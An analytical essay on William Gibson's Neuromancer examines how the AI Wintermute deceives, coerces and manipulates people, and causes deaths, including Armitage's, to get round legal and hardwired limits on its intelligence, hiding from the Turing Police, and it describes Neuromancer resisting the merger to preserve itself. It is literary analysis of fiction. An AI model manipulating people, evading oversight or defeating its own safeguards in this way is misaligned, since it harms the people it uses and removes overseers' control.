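# Wintermute in William Gibson's Neuromancer: an AI that manipulates people to remove its own limits

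## The novel, its plot and its two AIs

Wintermute is an artificial intelligence in William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), a science fiction novel about a group of criminals who break into the home of a very rich family. The family built and owns Wintermute. Wintermute wants to merge with a second AI, called Neuromancer, to form a single larger mind. The law forbids this, and Wintermute's builders left it unable to merge on its own, so it works through people. It hires some, threatens or deceives others, and kills several. For much of the book, the people working for it do not know its goal.

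Ace Books published the novel, Gibson's first, in July 1984 as one of its Ace Science Fiction Specials, a series in which the editor Terry Carr presented writers fairly new to the field. It won the Hugo, Nebula and Philip K. Dick awards, and was the first novel to win all three, according to EBSCO's reference article *Neuromancer by William Gibson*. Its 24 chapters are numbered continuously across four parts and a coda.

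### The setting

The story takes place some decades after 1984. Most of the stealing happens in the matrix, or cyberspace, a shared visual representation of the data in the world's computers. A user straps electrodes to the forehead, connects them to a computer called a deck, and sees each organisation's data as a bright geometric shape in an empty space. A nuclear power authority appears in chapter 3 as a stepped scarlet pyramid, and Wintermute appears in chapter 9 as a plain white cube. Gibson calls the matrix a "consensual hallucination". The hackers who steal from it are known as cowboys.

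Ice (short for "intrusion countermeasures electronics") is the defensive software around a computer system, and an icebreaker is a program that gets through it. Most ice only keeps intruders out, but the most dangerous kind can stop the brain of a hacker who touches it, through the link that shows him the matrix. Getting through ice takes time. Case, the book's main character, spends nine days working out a route through one media company's ice, and the Chinese military icebreaker he uses at the end needs an estimated six hours to get through a military target's ice.

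A construct is a recording of a person's mind that a computer can run as a program. It has the person's skills, obsessions and manner of speaking, but the recording does not change. In chapter 5 Case talks to the construct of his dead teacher, disconnects it and reconnects it, and it does not remember the conversation. It can keep track of events only after he links it to his own computer's memory. In chapter 8 the construct asks him to erase it when the job is over.

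AIs are rare and expensive in this world. Case explains in chapter 7 that some are not much smarter than dogs, while the best are as smart as the Turing Police will let them be. This agency, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, enforces legal limits on AI intelligence. An AI that starts looking for ways to make itself smarter can expect the agency to wipe it. As the construct says in chapter 10, "Every AI ever built has an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead." Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship, but the family corporation Tessier-Ashpool owns its software and the mainframe (a large central computer) it runs on.

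Tessier-Ashpool also owns most of Freeside, a spindle-shaped resort and banking centre orbiting the Earth. The family lives at one tip of the spindle in a private house, the Villa Straylight. Its members clone themselves and take turns in frozen sleep, so outsiders find it hard to tell which generation is in charge. Nobody has traded a share of the company on the open market for more than a hundred years.

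### The people Wintermute uses

- Case is a twenty-four-year-old hacker whose former employers caught him stealing from them and poisoned his nervous system, so that he can no longer enter the matrix.
- Molly is a mercenary with mirrored lenses sealed over her eyes and retractable blades under her fingernails, and she does the physical side of the burglaries.
- Armitage, a former special forces soldier, recruits, pays and commands the others on Wintermute's orders, and his personality is one that Wintermute built over the wreck of an officer named Willis Corto.
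- Peter Riviera is a drug-addicted performer and police informer whose implants let him make other people see whatever he imagines, and who takes pleasure in betraying those who love him.
- The Dixie Flatline is the construct of McCoy Pauley, the hacker who taught Case, and it owes its nickname to the times Pauley's brain activity went flat during a run.
- Lady 3Jane Tessier-Ashpool is an heiress living in the Villa Straylight, and the burglars need her because she knows the password.
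- The Zionites are members of a Rastafarian colony in orbit, two of whom, the pilot Maelcum and his companion Aerol, carry the team to Freeside and help it there.

### The plot

Molly finds Case in Chiba, a Japanese port city, where he lives by small criminal deals and is close to getting himself killed. Armitage offers to repair his nerves if he will work as a hacker again, and a clinic carries out the cure. Shortly afterwards, thieves murder Linda Lee, Case's former girlfriend, for some computer memory she had stolen from him (chapter 2). Back in the United States, Armitage tells Case that he now has fifteen slowly dissolving sacs of poison in his arteries and will lose access to the matrix again unless he finishes the job (chapter 3).

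The first task is to steal the Flatline construct from the media company Sense/Net. A gang called the Panther Moderns causes a lethal panic in the building with a false report of a drug attack, and Molly gets the construct out but breaks her leg (chapter 4). She and Case then investigate their employer, Armitage, and learn that he works for Wintermute. In Istanbul the team seizes Riviera, and Wintermute first contacts Case directly by ringing a hotel pay phone as he stands beside it (chapter 7).

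They travel to Freeside by way of the Zion colony. On Freeside, the Turing Police arrest Case, and Wintermute kills the arresting agents with machines it controls (chapter 13). Riviera catches 3Jane's attention with a stage show, and she invites him into the Villa Straylight, where he is supposed to let Molly in. Molly gets inside, but Armitage loses his mind, Wintermute causes his death in open space, and Riviera sides with 3Jane. Molly becomes their prisoner (chapter 18). Case and Maelcum enter the villa to rescue her and finish the job (chapter 19). When Case connects to the matrix from inside the villa, Neuromancer traps him in a simulated world, a beach where Linda Lee seems to be alive, and tries to persuade him to stay (chapter 20), but he refuses.

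Case and Maelcum then confront Molly's captors, and 3Jane turns against Riviera. While Case steers the icebreaker through the last defences, 3Jane speaks the password ("the word" in the novel), and the two AIs merge (chapter 23). In the coda, Case has been paid and is free of the poison, and Molly leaves him. The merged mind tells him it now extends through the whole matrix and has found signs of another mind like itself in old radio signals from Alpha Centauri. Later, while working in the matrix, he sees three small figures far off: a boy, Linda Lee, and himself.

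### The two AIs

Readers learn Wintermute's name in chapter 4 but don't learn the name of its twin, Neuromancer, until chapter 21, even though it is the book's title. Wintermute's mainframe is in Berne and Neuromancer's is in Rio de Janeiro. The Rio AI comes up in chapter 9, before readers learn its name, when the Flatline tells Case that the man it was copied from first suffered brain death while trying to get through the ice around an AI in Rio that belonged to Tessier-Ashpool.

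Roughly, Wintermute decides and acts, while Neuromancer has a self. EBSCO similarly calls Wintermute the decision maker and credits Neuromancer with "a true personality". Everything that happens to the team from the outside is Wintermute's work. It finds Armitage in a French hospital, supplies him with money and technology, opens the way to Zion and keeps the group moving towards the villa. But it has no settled identity. When it first sits down to talk with Case, in chapter 9, it appears as a smuggler he knew in Chiba and refers to itself as "I, insofar as I have an 'I'". It tells Case that he is dealing with something like a small part of the left brain of a man whose lobes have been cut apart, and that the whole is so far only a possibility.

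Wintermute gives this account while trying to win Case over, which is a reason for caution, but later chapters mostly support it. In chapter 19, 3Jane independently describes her mother's idea of joining the family to its AIs. Neuromancer also differs from Wintermute in the ways the account suggests. It has its own form, the boy Case meets on the beach.

"Planner" also slightly overstates what Wintermute is. It tells Case that planning, as he understands it, "isn't my basic mode", and that its greatest talent is improvisation. It had to work with the people it could get, and assembling the team took a very long time. Corto nearly failed as a recruit, and by chapter 9 Wintermute already expects the Armitage personality to break down within days. Wintermute pursues one goal through many steps, but it decides many of them as it goes along.

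The AI Neuromancer keeps copies of people. In *William Gibson*, a chapter-by-chapter study guide, Brians explains its name as a play on "necromancer", a magician who deals with the dead, with "neuro" for the nerves and a further pun on "romancer". The Linda Lee on the beach is one of these copies. Brians distinguishes her from the Flatline, a construct in read-only memory that stays fixed, whereas a construct in ordinary working memory, like Linda, can go on growing. The Flatline knows that it is dead and wants someone to erase it, while Linda talks, eats and responds to Case as though her life had continued in another place.

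Neuromancer also resists the merger, in part by trying to keep Case on the beach, since Wintermute cannot finish without him. The AIs' owners keep them apart, but only Wintermute is trying to reach the other, so it has to overcome its twin as well as the family and the Turing Police.

### Goals and kinds of influence

In chapter 10 Case asks the Flatline why Wintermute would pay someone to attack an AI that appears to be Wintermute itself. The Flatline answers that an AI is not human and that people cannot understand its motives. Distinguishing final goals from instrumental ones makes the question easier to answer. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, as a person may play the piano because she loves playing. An instrumental goal is one it pursues to achieve something else, as when a man saves for a car so that he can take a job in the next town. Wintermute's goal is the merger,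 and the money, the icebreaker and the crew are means to it.

Three more terms describe ways of getting other people to serve one's goals. Deception is causing someone to believe something false, as when a seller winds back the mileage on a used car. Coercion is getting someone to act by threatening harm, as when a landlord tells a tenant to drop a complaint or face eviction. Manipulation is steering a person's choice by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, as when someone asks a grieving relative for a loan on the evening of the funeral, when he is least able to think about it. Definitions differ on whether manipulation has to be hidden. The relative might see what is going on and still be unable to say no.

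One act can fall under more than one of these terms. When Armitage tells Case about the poison sacs, he coerces him by threatening to take the matrix away a second time. If the sacs did not exist, Armitage would also be deceiving him. Molly tells Case that nothing so subtle would show up on a scan, so he has no way to check. When he asks whether she thinks the story is true, she says "Maybe, maybe not" and adds that it "works either way."

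## What Wintermute is driven to do, and why it cannot do it alone

Wintermute tells Case what it wants several times but can never say why it has that goal. In chapter 14 it brings him to a copy of a junk-filled New York shop and speaks as the owner, a dealer in stolen software known as the Finn. It tells him that people are always building models, such as stone circles, cathedrals, pipe organs and adding machines, and that if the night's break-in works, they will at last have managed "the real thing". Wintermute doesn't explain the phrase, but George Mason University's *Neuromancer Part 4*, a set of course notes on the second half of the novel, interprets it as a created being that is truly independent. In the same speech Wintermute says it has no idea why it is here. When Case asks what will happen to it after the break-in, it answers, "I don't exist, after that. I cease."

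Case returns to this answer in chapter 17 because Armitage, who was supposed to have the poison sacs removed from Case's arteries, is dead. If Wintermute is about to vanish as well, Case wants to know who will tell him how to get rid of the sacs and who will get Molly out of the villa. Wintermute, again as the Finn, asks whether he knows about salmon, which have to swim upstream. "Well, I'm under compulsion myself," it says. "And I don't know why." Going through its speculations would take a couple of Case's lifetimes, but it has no answer. It is sure only that it will become part of something much bigger.

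It then adds that its present parts will still exist afterwards, and that Case will get his payoff. This is hard to reconcile with "I cease", and Wintermute has an obvious reason to reassure Case, who has just asked what will become of him and the others. The coda partly supports both statements. The merged mind tells Case "I'm not Wintermute now", but it still uses the Finn's face and has honoured Wintermute's debts. At the least, Wintermute expects its separate existence to end and goes ahead anyway, which counts against reading it as an agent bent on its own survival.

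The comparison with salmon also fits in a way that Wintermute does not mention. Most Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, so, like Wintermute, they are driven towards their own end for the sake of something that comes after them.

### Where the drive comes from

The fullest account of the drive's origin comes from 3Jane, who talks to Molly while holding her prisoner. In chapter 19 she says that her mother, Marie-France Tessier, commissioned both AIs and imagined the family living in symbiosis with them. The AIs would make the corporation's conscious decisions, and Tessier-Ashpool would be immortal, "a hive, each of us units of a larger entity". 3Jane has already said in chapter 18 that the people involved would have very little individual consciousness and would feel the more painful kinds of self-awareness only in certain heightened states. She thinks her mother regarded the evolution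 of the forebrain, which George Mason University's notes associate with personality, as a sort of sidestep.

Marie-France's husband, Ashpool, could not accept this direction for the family and strangled her. 3Jane has watched the killing in the corporation's records. The AI Neuromancer also mentions it in chapter 21, and Wintermute connects it with Ashpool's later suicide in chapter 17. 3Jane says the family lost all direction after the murder and shut itself up in the villa.

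In chapter 22, 3Jane recognises the beach where Neuromancer held Case as a place in Morocco where her mother, Marie-France, spent a summer alone as a girl, living in an abandoned blockhouse. Marie-France worked out the basis of her philosophy there, years before she married. *Social Simulation in William Gibson's Neuromancer*, a journal article, calls her vision the origin of the novel's entire plot and the furthest point in the past that Gibson explicitly mentions.

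The claim that Marie-France gave Wintermute its drive comes from Case, who reflects in the coda that she "must have built something into Wintermute", a compulsion to free itself and unite with Neuromancer. He has some grounds for this, because he glimpsed the structure of information she had created as the icebreaker went through the Tessier-Ashpool defences. But he is making an inference, and nobody confirms it. 3Jane says only that she suspects both AIs grew out of capacities her mother ordered designed into the original software. She also admits that she never really understood her mother, whom she seems to know largely from nearly a thousand hours of tapes. George Mason University's notes nevertheless state as fact that Marie-France built the compulsion in.

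Case is probably still right that somebody built the drive into Wintermute. Wintermute and Neuromancer are two halves of one thing, but only Wintermute wants to merge, which is easier to explain if somebody gave the drive to just one of them. Wintermute's comparison of itself to a man whose lobes have been cut apart might suggest that the drive comes from being half of something, but if incompleteness alone produced the drive, Neuromancer should have it too.

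Marie-France may well have supplied the drive to merge, but the novel gives more reason to doubt that the merger carries out her plan. When Case asks the merged mind whether it is what 3Jane's mother wanted, it says no, because she could not have imagined what it would be like. The hive of relatives that 3Jane describes also never comes about. No member of the family joins the merged mind, and afterwards 3Jane leaves to meet a brother she hasn't seen for some time.

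### Want, program or compulsion

It is mostly fair to say that Wintermute wants the merger. It pursues the merger for years, finds new means when old ones fail, and tells Case outright that it needs him. Taciuch, in the teaching notes *Neuromancer Discussion Questions & Issues*, writes that Wintermute wants to get beyond its hardwired limits, and that it "wants to become". But the word also suggests that Wintermute could say what is good about the merger, as a person who wants to emigrate can usually say what is good about the new country. Wintermute can only report that it will be part of something bigger, and it never claims that this would be an improvement.

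If 3Jane's suspicion and Case's inference are correct, Marie-France programmed Wintermute's goal. But "program" is a misleading word for how Wintermute behaves, because it doesn't follow steps written in advance. It calls improvisation its greatest talent. In chapter 17, it complains that its work would be simple if everyone were like the Flatline, a fixed recording that always does what Wintermute expects. Other people are less predictable. Molly, for example, walked in on Ashpool's suicide, although Wintermute's projections had given that little chance of happening.

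Wintermute and Case both use the word "compulsion", and it fits best because it describes a goal that Wintermute did not choose, cannot explain and apparently cannot give up. But the word can misleadingly suggest an inner struggle, like that of someone who hates checking the stove ten times before leaving the house and tries to stop. Wintermute shows no sign of resisting its drive or wishing it were gone. It is curious about the drive and has thought about it a great deal, but this has not led it to hold back. The merger can still be its final goal, since an agent doesn't need to have chosen or understood a final goal to have one.

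### What stands in its way

The law makes Wintermute's plan dangerous. The Flatline claims that the Turing Police would act within a nanosecond against an AI that tried to make itself smarter, and his image of a shotgun wired to every AI's forehead sounds like a built-in device. No such device goes off in the novel, and the Turing Police are slower than he claims. By chapter 13 they know that Wintermute is behind a conspiracy to augment an AI, yet it is still running, and the agents who arrest Case intend to take him to Geneva to testify at its trial. Gibson doesn't say whether the shotgun is a figure of speech or a real device that responds only when an AI tampers with itself, in which case Wintermute could get around it by hiring people to do the tampering.

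In either case, the law gives Wintermute a reason to stay out of sight and act through others. When Case hears in chapter 5 that an AI is backing Armitage, he doesn't believe it, because AIs aren't allowed autonomy. He assumes the orders come from the parent corporation. In chapter 10, the Flatline can't see how anyone would tell a move by the company from a move by its AI. This cover works for a while, but the payment for Case's surgery draws attention. The technique that repaired his nerves was so advanced that the clinic's owner applied for seven basic patents on it and came to control three medical research consortiums, which the Turing Police noticed. One of their agents tells Case that this may have been Wintermute's first mistake. Wintermute kills the three agents before they can get Case out of Freeside.

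Wintermute's physical limit is in its hardware. The Flatline guesses that Case is being sent in to cut "the hard-wired shackles" that stop the AI from getting any smarter. Chapter 23 supports this guess, since Wintermute directs Case to a lock that screens the hardwiring, deep inside the Tessier-Ashpool cores, the central store of the corporation's data. According to the Flatline in chapter 14, the two AIs generate the ice around these cores, so Wintermute has to hire someone to break through defenses it helps to maintain. Gibson never explains why it can't switch off its own share. Presumably its owners built it partly to guard the cores, and it has no more choice about that than about its drive.

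Wintermute can pay for the attack, but it needs someone to run the Chinese icebreaker. The program reaches Case through a firm in Frankfurt, and when he has his computer trace the firm's ownership, the chain of holding companies ends at Tessier-Ashpool, so the family's own business has supplied the weapon used against its data. The icebreaker works slowly, changing itself until it matches the ice so closely that the ice does not detect it. The Flatline does much of the piloting. For the last stretch, Wintermute relies on Case to steer the program past defences inside the cores that can tear it apart.

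Breaking the ice is useless unless someone also speaks the word to a computer terminal in the Villa Straylight at about the moment when Case and the Flatline get through. The terminal is a platinum and enamel head, set with pearls and lapis, that talks through tiny organ pipes. It stands on a glass pedestal in a small square room. Wintermute doesn't know the word. "I am that which knoweth not the word," it tells Case in chapter 14. Even if Case knew the word and said it, Wintermute still could not know it, because the ignorance is hardwired.

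Wintermute could not learn the password even by overhearing it, guessing it or torturing someone for it. An exchange in chapter 23 suggests how this limit might work. Case says the name Neuromancer aloud, and Wintermute replies that its twin's name is not something it can know. It has just heard the name but evidently cannot take it in. Gibson never spells out the password, but this parallel has led readers to think it is Neuromancer's name. When 3Jane finally gives the word, Gibson describes three high, pure notes and then writes "A true name." George Mason University's notes connect this with the belief, found in many cultures, that whoever knows a thing's true name can control it. Neuromancer itself expresses the same belief in chapter 21, telling Case that to call up a demon one must learn its name. However, three notes are not an obvious match for a name of four syllables.

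A mechanical lock protects the room with the head. Wintermute can open electronic locks and has already opened one for Case on Freeside, but Case realises in chapter 15 that a lock with no electronics would require a drone or a human agent. 3Jane calls the one guarding the head extremely complex and blames it on her father's Victorian tastes. She doesn't have a key. Wintermute had got a child to leave the key in a drawer, where Molly finds it.

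Wintermute can take over gardening robots, light aircraft and the villa's small repair drones, and a drone might conceivably have managed the lock. But Wintermute cannot know the word, so it cannot give it to a machine. It says only that "someone else" must learn the word and bring it to the terminal, and never says that this has to be a living human being. In practice it needs a person, because the word is in 3Jane's memory, and somebody has to get into the family's closed house and persuade or force her to say it.

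| Limit | Chapters | Human task it creates |
|---|---|---|
| The law caps an AI's intelligence, and the Turing Police enforce the cap | 7, 10, 13 | Armitage recruits, pays and commands the crew, so that Wintermute can stay hidden |
| Ice surrounds the corporation's cores and the lock on the hardwiring | 14, 23 | Case, with the Flatline's help, takes the icebreaker through |
| Only 3Jane is known to have the word, and she lives in a closed house | 8, 17, 19 | Riviera wins an invitation from her and is supposed to let Molly in |
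| Wintermute cannot know the word, even if someone tells it | 14 | Molly, and later Case as well, must get 3Jane to give it |
| A mechanical lock closes the room that holds the terminal | 15, 23 | A child hides the key, and Molly retrieves it and opens the door |
| The terminal must hear the word at the right time | 14, 23 | 3Jane has to be in the room and speak as Case breaks through |

The tasks also have to be finished at the same time. The icebreaker program takes hours to prepare its attack, and Molly and the others reach the door of the room with about five minutes to spare. This helps to explain why Wintermute needs a crew of specialists and why losing one of them is so serious. When 3Jane's bodyguard captures Molly, the icebreaker keeps working but nobody is left to fetch the word, so Wintermute has to send its hacker into the villa on foot.

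### Why install a drive and then block it?

Building a machine that must seek something it cannot get seems perverse only if one person was responsible for both the drive and the bar, and nobody in the novel says so. 3Jane credits her mother, Marie-France, with certain capacities in the software. The lock was the idea of her father, Ashpool, and the limit on intelligence comes from the law. Gibson doesn't say who made Wintermute unable to know the word. It could have been Marie-France, Ashpool as a precaution against his wife's plans, or engineers who had to satisfy the Turing Registry before they could switch the AI on. If it was someone other than Marie-France, there is no contradiction, because the drive and the bar came from people who wanted different things.

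If Marie-France did install both, the most natural explanation is that she wanted a person to decide when the merger would happen. The drive would keep Wintermute working toward it, but a family member would have to give the word to complete it. The terminal's location in the family's house fits this explanation. 3Jane also thinks she learned the word as a child, either in a dream or from her mother's diaries, so it probably came from Marie-France. And Marie-France was planning a life in which the family and the AIs would be joined, so it would make sense for a member of the family to complete the connection.

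On this reading, the safeguard left Wintermute trapped because Ashpool murdered Marie-France, who may have meant to speak the word herself. Wintermute still had the drive, but nobody was ever going to release it. The only person known to have the word was a daughter who did not understand its purpose. Nobody, then, would have intended Wintermute's long effort to get people to do what it could not do itself. This is speculation, but it assumes little beyond what 3Jane reports.

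The arrangement is also weak as a safeguard. It ensures that a person takes part in the merger but not that the person agrees freely, because the terminal cannot distinguish a word given willingly from one given under threat. When 3Jane gives the word in chapter 23, Molly's hands are round her throat. Case is shouting that if she refuses, nothing will ever change for her and she will end up like her father, tearing down the walls and building them again. She grows calm and seems to accept his argument. Perhaps she would have given the word without the threat, since she is bored with the villa and curious about what will happen.

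In a different explanation, Taciuch suggests that the Turing Police apparently would not allow Marie-France's union of family and AIs, which left the two AIs cut off. A bolder version is that Marie-France divided the project deliberately, to keep each AI within the legal limit and hide from the authorities what the two were meant to become. Several passages are at least compatible with this. 3Jane says her mother could be extremely secretive when she felt it necessary. She also says that the entity manipulating Molly is only "a sort of subprogram" of the AI in Berne, which roughly fits the idea that someone hid an extra purpose inside ordinary corporate software. The agents who arrest Case talk about Wintermute but never mention Marie-France or the AI in Rio. 3Jane also expects trouble from the Turing Police if she gives up the word.

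But both AIs are on the Turing Registry. The Finn has Wintermute's registry numbers in chapter 5, and in chapter 9 the Flatline recalls that his computer looked up the one in Rio in the registry, which also listed the company that owned it. If Marie-France hid anything, it must have been the plan, because the AIs themselves were on record. No character says that she separated them to deceive the authorities, or that the authorities made her do it. The opposition that 3Jane describes from her mother's lifetime came from Ashpool.

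A simpler reason for having two AIs is that they do different jobs. Wintermute makes decisions, and Neuromancer, as Case reflects in the coda, is a form of immortality. Marie-France wanted both for her family, and she may have had them built separately because they are separate problems. In the novel, the merger is clearly illegal and she kept secrets, so it is reasonable to guess that she split the AIs to fool the Turing Police, but no passage directly supports this.

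### Why Neuromancer resists

Taciuch finds Neuromancer's motives harder to make out than Wintermute's, but suggests that its programming may require it to stop the merger, or that it may simply want to survive. Nothing in the novel points to an instruction to resist, but there is good evidence that Neuromancer wants to survive. In chapter 23, when it has lost, it tells Case that it will die soon, "in one sense", and that Wintermute will too. It calls the copy of Linda Lee its last line of defence, and explains that it took her into itself hoping to bring Case there too and keep him.

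Both AIs expect the merger to end them, but only Neuromancer objects. It apparently lacks Wintermute's drive, and it has more to lose. Wintermute has little personality of its own and borrows a face whenever it needs to talk to someone. Neuromancer tells Case that it needs no mask, because "I create my own personality. Personality is my medium." It also has other people to think of, if the copies inside it are people. It says that it doesn't know Linda's thoughts and can't stop her from running into the sea, and it insists that to live there is to live. George Mason University's notes describe its aim as going on as it has been, which seems right, since it already has what it was made for and has no use for a larger mind.

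Marie-France commissioned both AIs, and her plan, as 3Jane and Case describe it, already contained their conflict. She wanted her family to live for ever, which calls for keeping each person intact, but she also wanted its members to have very little individual consciousness, which means dissolving most of what makes them separate. She seems to have given Neuromancer the task of preserving people, and Wintermute the task of making decisions and a need to merge with Neuromancer. Because Neuromancer was built around personality, it had good reason to distrust a plan that would make it part of something else.

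Her early death may have widened the gap. Neuromancer tells Case that she prepared the road to the land of the dead, but that her husband choked her "before I could read the book of her days". It doesn't explain the phrase, but one plausible meaning is that Neuromancer was supposed to record her mind and never did. If so, the AI she built to preserve people is missing the person who could have reconciled the two halves of the design. In chapter 19, 3Jane says that Neuromancer has not spoken to her in years, and she thinks it gave up.

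Its resistance has limits. On the beach it tells Case that the choice is his, and it lets him walk away. It then tells him that he has already won and that he should switch his view to Molly's senses, which puts him in the room with 3Jane just when he is needed to get the word out of her. For itself, it hopes only to keep Riviera's eyes, which it has taken for its own face because it finds them beautiful. On the novel's last page, the boy Case sees in the matrix still has them.

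## Armitage: a persona built over a broken soldier

Wintermute recruited Willis Corto before anyone else on the team. Most of what readers learn about him comes from a file that Case and the Flatline open on a London database in chapter 6. Wintermute later tells Case that it assembled this file itself (chapter 9), so the file may be unreliable. But Julius Deane, a Chiba smuggler, supports part of it in chapter 2, when he gives Case a similar account of the mission that ruined Corto before Case has heard of Wintermute. Oddly, the file has no ice around it, and Molly wonders whether Armitage even knows it exists.

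### Corto's history

Corto was a Special Forces colonel who took part in Screaming Fist, an attack on a Russian computer centre at Kirensk, in Siberia, during a three-week war. His team had trained for it for three years. They flew in on microlights, tiny aircraft stripped of weapons so that each could carry a hacker, a prototype deck and a virus called Mole IX. The team was through the ice and ready to release the virus when the Russians fired electromagnetic pulse weapons, which cut off the hackers and wiped the aircraft's flight controls. Lasers then brought the planes down. According to Deane, Corto's commanders knew about the pulse weapons and sent the team in anyway, "just to see".

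One group of survivors seized a Russian helicopter and flew it to Finland. They had no entry codes, and Finnish reservists fired on them with an antique cannon as they landed. Paramedics sawed Corto out of the wreck. He was blind and had lost both legs and most of his jaw.

Eleven months later a Congressional aide found Corto in a military facility in Utah. Congress was investigating Screaming Fist, and the aide offered him new eyes, new legs and cosmetic surgery before he testified. Corto said he would rather testify as he was, but the aide explained that the trials were televised and had to reach the voter. After surgery and rehearsals, Corto gave moving testimony that was "largely the invention of a Congressional cabal" trying to protect parts of the Pentagon. He gradually understood that he had helped save the careers of three officers who had suppressed reports about the pulse weapons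 at Kirensk.

After the trials, the aide took him to a restaurant in Washington and warned him about talking to the wrong people. Corto crushed the man's larynx with his fingers and walked out. He then worked with scientists defecting between corporations, and came to loathe them as he grew obsessed with betrayal. In Singapore he beat a Russian engineer to death and set fire to his hotel room. He oversaw a heroin factory in Thailand, worked as an enforcer for a gambling cartel, killed for pay in the ruins of Bonn and robbed a bank in Wichita. He says on a tape that suggests interrogation under drugs that one day everything went grey.

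French doctors diagnosed Corto with schizophrenia. He became catatonic, and they sent him to an institution near Toulon, where researchers were trying to reverse schizophrenia with "cybernetic models". They gave microcomputers to randomly chosen patients, who programmed them with help from students. Corto was the experiment's only success. In chapter 9, Wintermute confirms to Case that it reached Corto through one of these computers. The treatment itself may therefore have cured nobody, and the researchers may have credited it with a recovery that Wintermute caused.

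### How Wintermute built Armitage

Gibson never shows Wintermute building Armitage. In chapter 10, Case imagines a small computer whispering to Corto in a dark ward while a flat substitute for a personality slowly forms. The patients in the experiment programmed the computers, and no passage puts one inside Corto's body, so *Something Bigger*, an essay on the novel, misreads the experiment when it describes Armitage as an empty husk fitted with cybernetic models and microcomputers. Wang (2006) is more accurate in *The Power of Knowledge*, where he writes that Wintermute changes people using only a flow of information.

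Wang also calls Corto an "empty shell", but Wintermute's account contradicts this. Wintermute says that eating, excreting and masturbating were the best Corto could manage in Toulon, but that "the underlying structure of obsessions was there": Screaming Fist, his betrayal and the Congressional hearings. Wintermute needed these obsessions because it had to give Armitage a past.

Case works out in chapter 17 that Armitage was an edited version of Corto. Armitage remembers the mission and is proud of it. At their first meeting he tells Case that he was there when the military invented hackers like him, and when Case remarks that nobody got out of Screaming Fist, he grows tense and says that one unit made it back to Helsinki. But Case doubts that Armitage could recall the betrayal, or the planes going down in flames. If so, Wintermute had a practical reason to remove those memories. It needed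 a man who remembered his training well enough to plan a raid but would still take orders, and Corto, who remembered the hearings, had killed the person who was telling him what to do.

Armitage also needs someone to take orders from. The Flatline explains in chapter 16 that a General Girling trained Corto for Screaming Fist and then sold him out, and that Wintermute controls Armitage mainly through a construct of Girling. Wintermute impersonates other people to other characters, but impersonating Girling is particularly risky because Corto had every reason to hate him after the mission. The impersonation can work only as long as Armitage does not remember what Girling did.

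### What Armitage does for Wintermute

Wintermute uses Armitage for tasks that require a body, such as carrying a briefcase and handing over money. Armitage trades data for capital, and Molly notices that he has far more money than before. He pays the Panther Moderns in cash, charters transport and books hotels. On a trip to Macau he crosses into mainland China alone, and Case later suspects this was how he got the Chinese icebreaker. He also has an arrangement with the Yakuza, the Japanese crime syndicates, who hide him so well that Deane can find out almost nothing about him.

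Armitage also recruits the team. He hires Molly, offers Case a cure and later tells him about the poison sacs, and buys the help of a secret policeman in Istanbul to capture Riviera. Once the team is together, he commands it. He approves Case's plan for the Sense/Net theft, briefs everyone about Freeside using a hologram nearly three metres long, and overrules Molly when she threatens to withhold Riviera's drugs. Towards the end, a computer on his yacht relays messages to the villa from the London law firm that tracks which family members are awake.

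Wintermute could do some of this without Armitage. It uses the radio to persuade the founders of Zion to help, and it calls Case on a pay phone. But people who hear only a voice wonder who is behind it, whereas Armitage appears to be the person in charge. Until Molly buys information from the Moderns, she and Case know only that somebody very powerful is backing him. The disguise works less well on the Turing Police, who know his real name by chapter 13 and want him to testify against Wintermute in Geneva.

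### The early signs

The crew notice that something is wrong with Armitage almost at once:

- In chapter 2, while he is offering to repair Case's nerves, he suddenly looks to Case like a statue, "inert, enormously heavy".
- His face in chapter 3 is a handsome blend of the past decade's media stars, and his pale eyes make it look like a mask.
- Molly says in chapter 3 that he "gets orders", as if something tells him to go to Chiba and pick up a burnt-out addict at an absurd price.
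- She has also checked the records of Screaming Fist and found nobody named Armitage, and he doesn't resemble any photograph of the men who got out.

The leader of the Panther Moderns calls Armitage "Mr. Who" in chapter 4. In chapter 7, Molly says that he has no private life. She says that when he is alone, he sits and stares at the wall until something clicks, and then he goes to work for Wintermute.

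Case sees the blankness too, but in his experience people at the top of a business bury their personalities. He has watched Wage, a Chiba dealer, put on the same manner, although Wage had lovers and vices. Case has always supposed that powerful men slowly and willingly turn into parts of the organisations they serve, and in chapter 17 he realises that this belief let him accept Armitage's lack of feeling. Wintermute could pass Armitage off as a boss partly because people like Case expected a boss to be a little inhuman.

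### The collapse

When Wintermute first talks with Case face to face, in chapter 9, it tells him that Armitage is "not quite a personality" and that Corto is still in there somewhere. It can no longer keep the two in balance, and expects Armitage to stay stable for only "the next day or so". Two chapters later, after Riviera's show, Armitage is still staring at the empty stage, and the stem of his wineglass snaps in his hand as Case questions him. Case looks into his eyes and sees nothing there. Wintermute warns Case again in chapter 14 that Armitage is starting to go.

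Armitage breaks down in chapter 16, while the icebreaker is running and Molly is inside the villa. He calls Case from the yacht *Haniwa*, which has locked onto Maelcum's tug, and asks what Wintermute looks like when Case sees it. Case mentions the Finn and a pimp. "Not General Girling?" Armitage asks, and the screen goes blank. He evidently knows that he has been dealing with Wintermute, so the Girling construct cannot depend entirely on him believing it is the real general. But he now wonders what he has been looking at. The Flatline warns Case, in text in the corner of Molly's vision, that according to Wintermute, Armitage is cracking if he mentions Girling.

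Soon Armitage is ordering Maelcum to set course for Finland. His shirt is covered in blood, and he raves about Russians and betrayers. When he next appears on Case's screen, he has become Corto. He asks for damage reports, addresses Case as a fellow officer and weeps as he explains that Girling betrayed them. He thinks they can reach the Finnish border by nightfall the next day.

Case and Maelcum board the yacht to get the name of the enzyme that will free Case from the poison sacs. They find the pilot strangled with a wire and the ship's computer full of laser holes. Corto has locked himself in the bridge, which doubles as a lifeboat, and is preparing to launch it. Maelcum sees on the display that the seals are open. Case shouts a warning over the radio, but Corto tells him that one of them has to get out and testify, and that this time he means to tell the truth, "About Girling and the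 others".

Then the radio fills with static, scraps of Russian and a young American voice reporting that an aircraft is down. The lifeboat blows free with its hatch open, and the escaping air tears Corto out of his seat. Case thinks the voices are Wintermute's re-creation of the last minute of Screaming Fist. Maelcum thinks Wintermute must have overridden the device that should have prevented the launch. When Case accuses Wintermute of killing Armitage in chapter 17, it corrects the name. "Corto. Yeah. Armitage was already gone," it says, and adds that it had to do it.

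### Replacing a person and manipulating one

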